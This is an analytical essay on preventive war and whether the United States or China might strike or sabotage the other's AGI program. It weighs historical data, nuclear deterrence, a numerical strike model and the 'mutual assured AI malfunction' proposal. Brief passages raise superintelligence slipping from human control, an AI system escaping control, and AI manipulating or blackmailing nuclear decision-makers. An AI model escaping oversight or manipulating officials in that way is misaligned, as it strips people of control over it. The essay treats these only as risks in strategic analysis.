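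Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, counted such wars without investigating what each leader wanted. He took the 79 wars between states from 1816 to 1997 that caused more than a thousand battle deaths. He used existing databases to identify which state first attacked in strength and which states were revisionist, meaning they wanted to overturn the status quo. He reasoned that a state that was content with the status quo but still attacked a revisionist must have feared something.

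| Attacker | Defender | Wars | Lindley's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content with the status quo | Revisionist | 15 | Almost certainly preemptive or preventive |
| Content with the status quo | Content with the status quo | 2 | Probably preemptive or preventive |
| Revisionist | Revisionist | 9 | Possibly preemptive or preventive |
| Revisionist | Content with the status quo | 53 | Neither |

Between 19 per cent (15 of 79) and 33 per cent (26 of 79) of the wars were preemptive or preventive. To narrow the range, Lindley compared how strong the attackers were. The attacker had on average 45 per cent of the two sides' combined power in the 15 clearest cases and 70 per cent in the 53 wars of ambition. The average for all 26 possible cases was 48 per cent, about what we would expect if 8 of the 11 doubtful wars resembled the clear ones and the other 3 resembled the wars of ambition. Counting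 those 8 would give 23 preemptive or preventive wars out of 79, or 29 per cent.

The estimate is rough because it assumes that weak attackers were afraid and strong ones ambitious, although a state can be both strong and afraid. It also combines preemption with prevention, because the databases do not record how imminent a threat was. The 15 clear cases include Japan's attack on Russia, but also the American war in Vietnam, which Lindley admits is an odd fit, and the 1969 "Football War" between El Salvador and Honduras. They exclude 1914, because the databases list Austria-Hungary as both the attacker and the revisionist. Pearl Harbor is not a separate case, because it is part of a world war that Germany started.

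Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) concludes that the most dangerous state is a militarily dominant state in decline. Copeland argues that a rising state has no reason to attack early, since it can win more easily by waiting. In Copeland's view, German leaders started both world wars only after they saw decline ahead, and a declining great power also started each of the seven earlier major wars that the book covers. The risk is highest when leaders think the decline will be deep and inevitable.

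Copeland and Lindley seem to disagree about who starts preventive wars. In Copeland's account, the attackers are the strongest states in the system, while in Lindley's they are on average slightly weaker than their victims. Part of the difference comes from which wars they study and how they measure power. Lindley includes small wars and uses an index that combines population and industry with military strength. Copeland studies contests for supremacy and separates military power from economic strength and long-term potential, so a state can lead militarily while its industry declines relative to its rivals'.

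Copeland's theory is less reassuring than Schub's finding that states near parity tolerate larger shifts in power. Copeland thinks a declining state needs clear military superiority before attacking only in a system with several great powers, where it would have to fight many of them. With only two great powers, the declining one may attack when they are roughly equal, and sometimes even when it is weaker. This matters for AI competition because, if the United States and China now form such a pair, near parity protects them less than Schub's finding suggests.

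The essay *The Past and Future of War* blames great-power wars on leaders whose hubris makes them seek hegemony, rather than on fear. Its examples include imperial and Nazi Germany. Fischer's account of 1914 is closer to this view than to Copeland's.

Copeland's evidence also has a selection problem common to case studies. Even if declining powers started most major wars, most declining powers may not start wars. Lemke (2003) addressed this problem in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*. He defined the motive in measurable terms, checked how often it was present when wars began and estimated its effect on the probability of war. The motive was often present, but it had no consistent statistical effect.

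This result is compatible with Copeland's history. Suppose that one state is declining relative to the other in 60 per cent of the pairs that go to war and in 60 per cent of the pairs that stay at peace. A historian would find fear of decline behind most of the wars, but knowing only that a state was declining would not help anyone predict war.

Lemke's result may also miss the most dangerous shifts. Levy points out that the standard data measure gradual changes in population, industry and armed forces, but not sudden steps such as the completion of a railway, an army reform or a nuclear program. Levy thinks such steps helped to produce the preventive motive in 1904 and 1914. AGI would be a sudden step too, so a null result based on gradual shifts is little reassurance about it.

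*Preventive War and Sovereign Debt* (2022) presents a model in which less probable but more extreme power shifts are the most dangerous. The strike condition treats a 10 per cent chance of losing 1,000 the same as a certain loss of 100, but in the model the first may be worse. Many officials would probably describe a rival's AGI this way, as unlikely to give the rival dominance but disastrous if it did. The result about extreme shifts comes from the model alone. The article tested a different prediction, that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely, by extending Lemke's study of major powers from 1816 to 1992.

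Regime type could matter too. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) reports that declining authoritarian leaders preferred preventive war and that no democracy had ever started one. Levy considers this too strong but finds it plausible that democracies are more constrained. All three attackers described above had authoritarian or only partly democratic governments. RAND classifies the 2003 US invasion of Iraq as a preventive attack, so the rule holds at most for democracies facing strong states. It can't be used to predict what China would do if it were the one falling behind.

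### Whether nuclear weapons ended the pattern

Lindley's list includes nine wars between 1816 and 1945 in which great powers fought on opposite sides, or about one every 14 years. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea until 1953, before China had nuclear weapons. Great powers have not fought each other since. If such wars had kept starting at random at the old rate, we would expect about five in the 73 years since Korea, and the chance of none would be less than 1 per cent.

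The old wars came in clusters, with gaps of more than thirty years between some of them, so a long peace is less surprising than this figure implies. But a change in the underlying risk is the best explanation. It is harder to say how much nuclear weapons contributed, because the period also brought American alliances, more trade and the memory of two world wars. War among the great powers was also already becoming less common well before 1945. *The Past and Future of War* estimates that they were at war 95 per cent of the time in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, 71 per cent in the eighteenth and 29 per cent between 1815 and 1914.

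The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1985 that the likelihood of preventive war had been "close to zero" for most of the nuclear age, but that preemption had been considerably more likely. Eisenhower, for example, ruled out preventive war but not preemption. Nuclear-armed states have still been attacked, and four cases show what attackers have been willing to try.

Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces on 6 October 1973 in Sinai and the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured six years earlier. Israel had not admitted to having nuclear weapons, but other governments believed it did. Egypt planned to cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land that its anti-aircraft missiles could cover, so that President Anwar Sadat could bargain for the rest of Sinai. Neither country tried to conquer Israel within its pre-1967 borders. Israel's nuclear weapons may have encouraged that restraint,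 but Egyptian generals also had a conventional reason for it, because Israeli aircraft would have devastated their army beyond the missiles' range. Israel considered striking first on the morning of the attack but decided against it. RAND attributes that decision to political drawbacks that outweighed considerable military advantages.

In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers posing as militants seized mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. Pakistan hoped to threaten the road supplying Indian troops farther north and to force India to negotiate over Kashmir. India drove the soldiers back with artillery and aircraft, but its government ordered the armed forces not to cross the line, even though crossing would have made the fighting easier. About 500 Indian soldiers died, along with a disputed number of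 Pakistanis. The Caravan's *Foggy Slope to Armageddon* describes Kargil as a rare case of intense but limited violence between nuclear powers.

India went much further in May 2025. Gunmen had killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, and India accused Pakistan of organizing the attack. Pakistan denied it and called the killings a false flag operation, according to BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026). On 7 May, India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure. Two were in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland, in cities long linked to anti-Indian militants. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) interprets the strikes mainly as a coercive signal, because Pakistan had ample warning and had probably moved most of the militants away.

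India avoided Pakistani military targets on that first night, and neither side appears to have flown a manned aircraft into the other's airspace during the four days of fighting. The conflict still escalated. Pakistan probably shot down several Indian aircraft on 7 May, both countries used armed drones, and by 10 May India was bombing Pakistani air bases. Fewer than 200 people died before the United States helped arrange a ceasefire. BASIC says the two governments outsourced control of the escalation to third parties, which would be hard to do in a war between the United States and China.

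Ukraine's raid of 1 June 2025 is the most relevant of the four to AI because it damaged part of a great power's nuclear forces. Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and launched them from trucks near four air bases. Its security service said the raid hit 41 aircraft and eliminated 34 per cent of Russia's strategic cruise missile carriers, according to OSW's *Ukraine deals blow to Russian strategic aviation* (2025). CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers* gives a lower but still serious toll, supported by images, of about eleven bombers destroyed or damaged.

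Ukraine attacked the bombers because Russia was using them to launch missiles at Ukrainian cities. CSIS notes that the raid met one of the conditions for nuclear use in Russia's published doctrine, because the doctrine covers attacks that would disrupt a nuclear response. Yet Moscow's public reaction in the following days was muted, with no sign of a change in its nuclear posture. Ukraine has kept attacking Russian air bases. Cole reports in *Map Shows Long Range Ukraine Strike That Damaged Five Jets* that in November 2026 Ukraine said it had hit five aircraft at Savasleyka, about 420 miles from the border, where Russia bases jets that carry Kinzhal missiles.

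Ukraine's raid on Russian bombers is weak evidence that nuclear powers will tolerate more than deterrence theory suggests. Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, so the raid added little to the danger it faced. The raid also left most of Russia's deterrent untouched. Eight of the damaged aircraft belonged to a nuclear bomber force of about 65, and bombers carry only about a fifth of Russia's strategic warheads. If those warheads are spread evenly over the bombers, the raid affected between 2 and 3 per cent of the total. Russia could absorb that loss, but the United States or China might react very differently to an attack that it expected would leave it permanently behind in AI.

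The attackers in these four cases wanted to gain territory or leverage, get relief from bombing, or punish an enemy. None was trying to stop a great power's rise. The same is true of Argentina, which seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982. A country can absorb such an attack, or answer it in kind, without losing its international standing, which makes it possible for both sides to stop.

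### Choosing a comparison for AI

A strike on an American or Chinese AI program would have three features that no past attack has combined. The table leaves out raids on nuclear programs during ongoing wars.

| | Target was a great power | Target had nuclear weapons | Attacker wanted to stop a rise in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes on nuclear programs, 1981–2026 | No | No | Yes |
| The wars of 1904, 1914 and 1941 | Yes | No | At least in part |
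| The four attacks on nuclear-armed states, 1973–2025 | Only Russia | Yes | No |
| A strike on an American or Chinese AI program | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The closest cases are the Soviet threats against China in 1969, which may have been a bluff, and American plans in the 1950s to attack the Soviet Union. Neither led to a strike, which is encouraging, but two cases are weak evidence.

The prospect of a ruinous war has not always stopped great powers from attacking each other. Moltke foresaw the ruin of Europe and Yamamoto doubted that Japan could fight beyond a year, but their governments went to war anyway. The case for expecting restraint therefore has to depend on nuclear weapons in particular, because they take away the hope that winning will bring safety. The wars since 1945 fit that argument well, since states that attacked a nuclear power mostly chose aims that did not threaten its survival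 or its deterrent.

Sceptics can cite the older wars as evidence that leaders who expect a deep and permanent decline may gamble at even odds or worse. Levy cites psychological research showing that people tend to take more risks when they expect to lose. Leaders also misjudge those odds. In Lindley's data, the states that started wars won 73 per cent of them in the nineteenth century but only 33 per cent after 1945. A government that attacked a rival's data centres might expect the rival to settle, as Japan expected the United States to do.

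American and Chinese leaders know that each country can destroy the other's cities, whereas Japan's leaders in 1941 did not know that the United States could destroy theirs. The wars of 1904, 1914 and 1941 would be a good guide to AI only if a leader believed either that the rival would not retaliate or that living under the rival's AGI would be as bad as nuclear war.

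## Whether AGI could be worth the cost of striking a nuclear-armed rival

The United States and China have each lived for decades with a rival that could destroy some of their cities. Their own nuclear weapons have given that rival a strong reason not to try, so one more hostile arsenal would change little. But some people expect AGI to remove this deterrent, or to make one country so strong that it no longer matters. A leader who believed that might see L, the feared loss in the strike condition, as far larger than any loss a rival's bomb could cause.

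### What a rival might fear more than another arsenal

Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, lists four capabilities that advocates of AGI think it could give a state, though he does not endorse their view. Each could matter more to a rival than another nuclear arsenal, for a different reason.

| Expected capability | Why it might be worse than another nuclear arsenal |
|---|---|
| Military and cyber offence that other states cannot resist | A new arsenal threatens a rival's cities but leaves its own weapons intact. An irresistible offence could destroy or disable them. |
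| Defences that make a state invulnerable, even to a large nuclear attack | The rival could no longer punish an attack, so it could no longer deter one. |
| Explosive economic growth | An arsenal is an expense. Growth would pay for more weapons of every kind. |
| Control of information, including tools to manipulate other countries' politics | An arsenal can frighten a government. Manipulation could replace the government or change what it wants. |

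Offence and defence would be far more dangerous together. An attack that destroyed 90 per cent of a 600-warhead arsenal, roughly the size of China's, would leave 60 warheads, and a defence that stopped 90 per cent of all 600 would let the same number through. Using both would cut the number to six, which could still kill millions of people.

An advantage from economic growth would take longer to build. If two economies start out equal and AGI lets one grow at 30 per cent a year while the other grows at 5 per cent, the faster one will be more than eight times as large after ten years. Such a gradual advantage would mainly frighten a government that expects the leader to stay ahead. Frelinger and Mueller think the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage drives the race.

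Control of information is the hardest of the four to compare with a bomb. Deterrence depends on leaders who recognize an attack and are willing to retaliate. A country that could manipulate another's politics might drive such leaders from office, or persuade them that nobody had attacked.

### The case for very high stakes

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions usually made by people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. The paper does not defend either assumption, but argues that anyone who accepts both should expect the race to lead to an attack.

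On these assumptions, the worst outcome for a state is to fall under an enemy's total control. China and Russia would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their existence, because it could make their nuclear weapons useless. They would have to act before the Americans finished it, since afterwards they could no longer deter anyone.

Katzke and Futerman concede that full nuclear retaliation would threaten the attacker about as much as the American project would. They think an attacker might still expect to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or perhaps tactical nuclear weapons, since the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear war. In the strike condition, they treat L as about equal to D, the damage from retaliation, and rely on r, the chance of retaliation, being low. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which players who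 fall behind regularly turn to military force, though those players face no real retaliation.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues' collection, thinks the speed of AI progress makes an attack more likely. The Cold War became somewhat stable only after the two sides had spent a long time working out the idea of mutually assured destruction and building diplomatic and military contacts. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them. AI could change the strategic balance within weeks or months, as it regularly changes the standing of competing companies. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike, even on incomplete evidence. Brundage calls this preemptive war, but he is describing preventive war.

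Sarah Kreps disagrees with Brundage about speed. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody can tell how close a rival is to AGI, so a fast and visible race might leave less time for misjudgment. Both could be right, since a fast race might shorten that period and also give leaders less time to think during it.

Rendall and colleagues add that a country that built superintelligence might lose control of it, with consequences that could include human extinction. A promise not to misuse the technology would not reduce this risk, because a friendly government could lose control as easily as a hostile one. Katzke and Futerman expect the risk to be highest if AI improves quickly enough to give someone a decisive advantage.

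Fear of extinction could raise L above D, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. But a government that is also racing to build AGI would have trouble justifying a strike on those grounds, because its own laboratories pose the same danger.

Some economists have argued that fear of catastrophe would not slow the race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) builds a mathematical model of two rivals deciding when to deploy AGI, and assumes that a failed AGI would ruin both, whichever one deployed it. The loss from ruin then appears in both rivals' payoffs and cancels out of the decision whether to go first, so a bigger catastrophe deters them no more than a small one.

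Nuclear retaliation does not cancel out in this way, because a government can avoid it by not attacking. Fear of disaster might therefore stop a government from bombing its rival even if it does not stop it from racing. Tan also assumes that the loser of the race is left with almost nothing, an assumption that James Fearon rejects.

### Fearon's case that nuclear weapons would still protect

Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, accepts that AGI could transform economies and battlefields, but denies that it would let a state conquer a rival with well-protected nuclear forces or dictate to that rival on matters of survival.

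He argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To undo that, AGI would have to enable either an attack that destroyed all of the enemy's nuclear forces or an almost perfect defence.

The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at nearly the same moment. Thousands of things would have to go right the first time, and nobody could rehearse the operation at full scale. If it had 1,000 essential steps, each with an independent 99.9 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeeded would be only 37 per cent. At 99.99 per cent per step, it would be 90 per cent. Without a realistic test, a leader could not know which figure to believe. The defender could also make the task harder by adding decoys.

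Even a perfect missile shield would not make cities safe, because a bomb can arrive by other routes. A state could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy country the way traffickers smuggle drugs, or send them into its harbours on underwater drones. Russia, worried about American missile defences, has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon. In 2025 Ukraine got its drones deep into Russia by truck, even though Russia was at war and had strong reason to look for them.

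The defender has many other countermeasures, most of which do not require AGI. It can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks and keep random codes on paper, where no hacker can reach them. Its generals can choose routes by tossing a coin in private, which no machine can predict. And if new sensors made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, respectively, out of reach of enemy anti-submarine forces.

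Fearon uses North Korea to show that wealth does not enable a country to conquer a nuclear-armed state. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but the United States cannot safely invade it and has not been able to make it give up its weapons. Before nuclear weapons, a country so weak would have needed a powerful ally to survive. An economic boom from AGI would add to a state's wealth, an advantage that already does the United States little good against North Korea.

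Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result, and a crisis between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival will usually accept more risk than one that merely wants to dominate it.

If Fearon is right, the loser of a race to AGI would give up a good deal but keep its independence. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, describe a possible version of this outcome, in which a country with AGI could expect to win wars fought in third countries and its rival could no longer project military power around the world. For example, the United States might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still deter an invasion of its own territory. That loss would be serious,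 but it would hardly justify a 30 per cent chance of nuclear war.

### Where Fearon's argument could fail

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming a nuclear power has been too expensive rather than impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins any spending contest. Pimpale thinks a country with a large lead in AI could automate most of the engineering and office work in its arms industry and reverse that ratio by the mid-2030s.

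Such a country could afford radar and laser satellites to look for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles would also let it use smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make a leader less reluctant to order it.

Pimpale's figures do not quite support the reversal. He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper, which would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. In his example of a clear advantage, an interceptor costs $100,000, which would require a hundredfold reduction. Orbital interceptors also could not stop a bomb in a shipping container. Pimpale's argument is still the best objection to Fearon, because it requires only ordinary engineering, though a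 great deal of it, by a state whose rival cannot keep up.

Fearon's countermeasures also take time. Construction of the US Navy's first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads usually take a decade, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). In the paper's assessment, modifying present systems probably would not protect them against the weaknesses AI might find. It recommends preparing many different ways to strike back, which is close to Fearon's advice.

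A scenario in a paper published by OpenAI shows how badly such schedules could fail. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century of ordinary progress by 2040, before the last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. The tenfold figure is an assumption, not a forecast.

An attacker would face delays too, because it would have to manufacture and launch the satellites, and the rival would see them going up. Mueller expects AGI to take more than a few years to spread through armed forces and economies, and Fearon points out that a brilliant weapon design still needs factories and trained troops. Brundage's comparison with companies is misleading here, because a company can overtake a competitor by releasing a better model, without the manufacturing an army needs.

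Cyberattacks are the main exception, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. If the nuclear balance did change within weeks, an attack on command systems would be the most likely cause. But Fearon thinks such an attack would disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government. Some states also have systems meant to retaliate even after their command networks fail, according to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, and Lalwani, a former White House official, doubt that many leaders would risk even a first strike that was 95 per cent effective, since it would leave a rival that had 600 warheads with 30.

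Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons. He thinks mind control on that scale is fanciful and expects AI propaganda mostly to make people more distrustful. But his argument is chiefly about invasion and open threats, and a country could lose its independence without either. If it came to depend on a rival's AI for its industry, computer security and much of its news, there might never be a point at which launching a missile made sense.

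Fearon doubts the value of trying to define superintelligence, since by assumption nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues make the more general objection that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is fair, but it gives a government no basis for choosing a probability. If nobody can say what superintelligence could do, nobody can show that q, the chance that a rival's program would bring the feared loss, is high.

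Deterrence might also survive in a more dangerous form. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a frightened nuclear power could let more people order a launch, build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically, or threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile and cause a nuclear winter. If such measures added half a percentage point a year to the risk of nuclear war, the added risk over twenty years would be nearly 10 per cent. In the worked case, retaliation does damage of 500, so the expected loss would be about 48. A strike with a 30 per cent chance of success would avert only about 14 of that loss, so this danger would not justify a strike by itself.

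Finally, Fearon's argument can lower L only for leaders who believe it, and leaders may act on fears that he has good reasons to reject. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of Rendall's co-authors, note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the mere impression that an enemy could find a country's missiles and submarines might undermine deterrence. Mueller likewise thinks stability depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders expect it to do.

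### How high the stakes would have to be

In the worked case of a strike on a nuclear-armed rival, the expected cost was 155. With s as the chance that the strike stops the program durably, it breaks even when

L = 155 / (s × q)

With the original values of 0.3 for s and 0.2 for q, L must reach about 2,583, or five times the damage of retaliation. If a leader instead put s at 0.7 and q at 0.9, L would need to reach only about 246, or half the damage of retaliation.

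| L needed to break even | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.3 | 2,583 | 1,033 | 574 |
| s = 0.5 | 1,550 | 620 | 344 |
| s = 0.7 | 1,107 | 443 | 246 |

High stakes alone rarely make the strike worthwhile. If a leader keeps the original values of s and q but raises L tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, the strike averts an expected loss of 60, still far less than its cost of 155. Confidence alone is not enough either. Raising s and q to 0.7 and 0.9 while leaving L at 100 gives 63. Making both changes gives 630, about four times the cost. The worrying case is therefore a leader who thinks the stakes are enormous and is also sure that the threat is real and that the strike would work.

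Because confidence matters so much, partial reassurance could be enough to prevent an attack. For a leader who puts s at 0.7 and L at 300, a strike is worthwhile only if q is above 0.74, so lowering q from 0.9 to 0.7 would prevent it. Patell and Guest make the same point without numbers, arguing that the United States might not have to reassure its rivals completely. They also explain that reassurance is difficult because American restraint today is a poor guide to how the United States would behave with vastly more power, and because a later government might have different aims.

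A leader would also find it hard to be confident about s and q at the same time. In 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the test had happened. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* predicts no equivalent way to detect a breakthrough in AI. A government that waited for better evidence might miss its chance. Pimpale thinks attacks on a rival's AI program would work only before the rival had trained sufficiently capable systems.

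Invented values show how the two terms could pull against each other.

| Timing of the strike | s | q | L needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years before the rival could have AGI | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1,292 |
| As the rival's AI begins to improve itself quickly | 0.4 | 0.5 | 775 |
| After the rival has AGI | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1,722 |

The best moment to strike comes in the middle, and even then the loss would have to be 1.5 times as bad as nuclear retaliation to justify it. A strike would look more attractive if the rival relied on one enormous data centre and its progress were easy to see, because s and q could then both be high.

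### When subjugation seems as bad as nuclear war

Many of the values in these tables exceed 500, the damage from retaliation, and some leaders might not be able to conceive of a loss that large. A state under a rival's total control has lost everything, but so, more or less, has a state whose cities are in ruins. If a leader ranks the two equally, as Katzke and Futerman's assumptions imply, then L equals D. Dividing both sides of the strike condition by D gives

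s × q > r + K/D

where K is the direct cost of the attack. In the worked case the right side is 0.31. The chance that the strike prevents subjugation must therefore be greater than the chance that it brings nuclear retaliation, with a small allowance for the direct cost. It makes no difference how terrible the two outcomes are, as long as they are equally terrible.

With s at 0.3, the leader should hold back even if subjugation is otherwise certain, because q times s would be 0.3, just below the 0.31 threshold. With s at 0.7, the strike is worthwhile if q is above 0.44. Even a leader who dreads subjugation as much as nuclear war therefore needs good reasons to think both that subjugation is coming and that bombing would prevent it.

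Nuclear retaliation is easier to believe in than subjugation by a rival's AGI. Retaliation could come within hours, from weapons the attacker's generals have studied for decades. Subjugation would come later, if at all, and in the meantime the lagging country might steal the technology or negotiate. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or close the danger is.

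But the more immediate danger isn't necessarily the more likely one. A leader who puts the chance of subjugation (q) at 0.9 and the chance of nuclear retaliation (r) at 0.3 thinks subjugation is three times as likely. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that either country might fear economic, technological and military subjugation if it thought the other was on the verge of superintelligence. A leader in that position might not expect a second chance to act.

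The attacker's belief in AGI would do less to justify a strike if the victim shared it. A government that expected AGI to decide world dominance would fight hard to keep its own program, and it would bid higher in Fearon's auction. If r rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the expected cost of the strike would rise to 305. Even the confident leader (s = 0.7, q = 0.9) would then need an L of about 484 to justify striking, almost as bad as nuclear retaliation.

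A state can also lose power without being subjugated. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, examines the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. It defines near-total disempowerment as either the Communist Party losing power or China ceasing to be a great power. These outcomes are very different. Britain, for example, stopped being a first-rank great power after 1945 but remained rich and secure.

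The Soviet Union lost much more between 1989 and 1991, when its allies in Eastern Europe abandoned it and then the state broke up. Its leaders had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons but did not start a war with the West to prevent this. The parallel is imperfect because the causes were largely internal and Mikhail Gorbachev did not expect NATO to invade. But it shows that the government of a nuclear superpower can accept a catastrophic decline without attacking its rival.

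Katzke and Futerman mention Arthur Compton, a physicist who faced a similar choice as one of the leaders of the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War. Some of the project's scientists worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere, and Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. People in a subjugated country could at least go on living, and later generations might win back their freedom. But that might not reassure a ruler who expected the rival to overthrow and execute him.

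## Whether sabotage would lower the cost of attacking a rival's AI program

A government that wanted to slow a rival's AI program could corrupt software, damage equipment or recruit an insider instead of bombing it, and then deny involvement. Governments have used such methods against great powers as well as weak states, so their reluctance to bomb great powers may not extend to covert action.

In the early 1980s, France gave the United States a list of the Western technology that Soviet spies were trying to obtain, and the CIA arranged for some of it to arrive with hidden faults. Gus Weiss, a White House official who worked on the operation, later wrote in a CIA journal that rigged computer chips had ended up in Soviet military equipment and that defective plans had disrupted chemical plants. Outsiders cannot check much of this account, and historians dispute a later claim that the sabotage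 blew up a Siberian gas pipeline. If Weiss is roughly right, the Soviet Union's tens of thousands of nuclear warheads did not deter the CIA from sabotaging its industry and military equipment.

The United States and China already prepare for sabotage. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had broken into networks that run American energy and water systems, so they could disrupt those systems in a crisis. China denied it. Washington publicly accused China and cleaned up the networks, but the hackers had apparently not damaged anything yet.

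### The argument for mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang say they think the threat of sabotage could help keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, as a counterpart to mutual assured destruction. Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would have to expect them to disable its project before it was finished.

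Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival controls it. States will therefore not wait to see what happens, and because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, no state can count on completing one that frightens the others. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position and that governments should try to make it more stable.

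Their argument depends on three assumptions about AI projects.

- **Visibility.** A state must be able to tell when a rival's project becomes dangerous. Hendrycks suggests watching for an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. He expects this to last for months before it produces superintelligence, which would give spies time to notice.
- **Vulnerability.** Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that advanced AI needs data centres too large to hide easily, that most laboratories have lax security and that the supply of advanced chips is fragile. A country could fix these weaknesses, but the effort might cost it its lead.
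- **Controlled escalation.** An attacker can begin with covert sabotage and move up to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities and finally wider hostilities. Each step warns the victim and gives it a chance to stop.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to discuss which projects they would not tolerate, accept inspections, and keep data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. These measures should keep down the chance of major retaliation, which is r in the strike condition.

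Oscar Delaney of IAPS restates the argument as three claims, with China as the attacker. The first is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. The second is that China would then carry out attacks that delayed the American program by at least six months. The third is that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70 per cent and each of the others about 60 per cent, assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these gives a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as described.

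The same figures imply a 42 per cent chance that China attacks and causes a serious delay, and a 17 per cent chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. These are one researcher's guesses, and Delaney points out that the probabilities depend on one another, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected the Americans to fight. The estimates need not conflict with Burdette and Demelash's view that war is unlikely, because Delaney counts cyberattacks and thinks China is far more likely to use those than missiles.

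China might also prefer to steal American models. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller suggests that Beijing could let the Americans reach AGI first and then try to make better use of the technology. A country with that plan would want the American program to keep running.

### Whether a rival could see the danger in time

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. They think MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three.

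| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Does MAIM share it? |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack crosses an unmistakable line | No. AI can advance in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. |
| The victim can see the attack coming | No. A state could hide or disperse a project, and outsiders may misjudge what an AI system can do. |
| The victim knows who attacked | No. AI could imitate another country's methods. |
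| The victim can still retaliate | Unclear. Nobody knows what an AI-enabled first strike would destroy. |
| Retaliation is almost certain to succeed | Unclear. The target could rebuild or move its project. |
| The weapons do not act on their own | Unclear. An AI system might escape human control. |
| Both sides understand the situation | Not yet. |

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong test. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it is complete. A government that expects to lose its project has reason to hesitate even if it would never learn who stopped it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. They call those efforts preemption, but in the sense used here they are prevention.

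This is a good answer on attribution and retaliation, but a saboteur acting on a forecast needs a clear line and good visibility even more than a government responding to a missile attack does. The comparison with Iran has become less reassuring since Hendrycks and Khoja made it in September 2025, because the United States and Israel went from limited strikes to a much larger war in February 2026.

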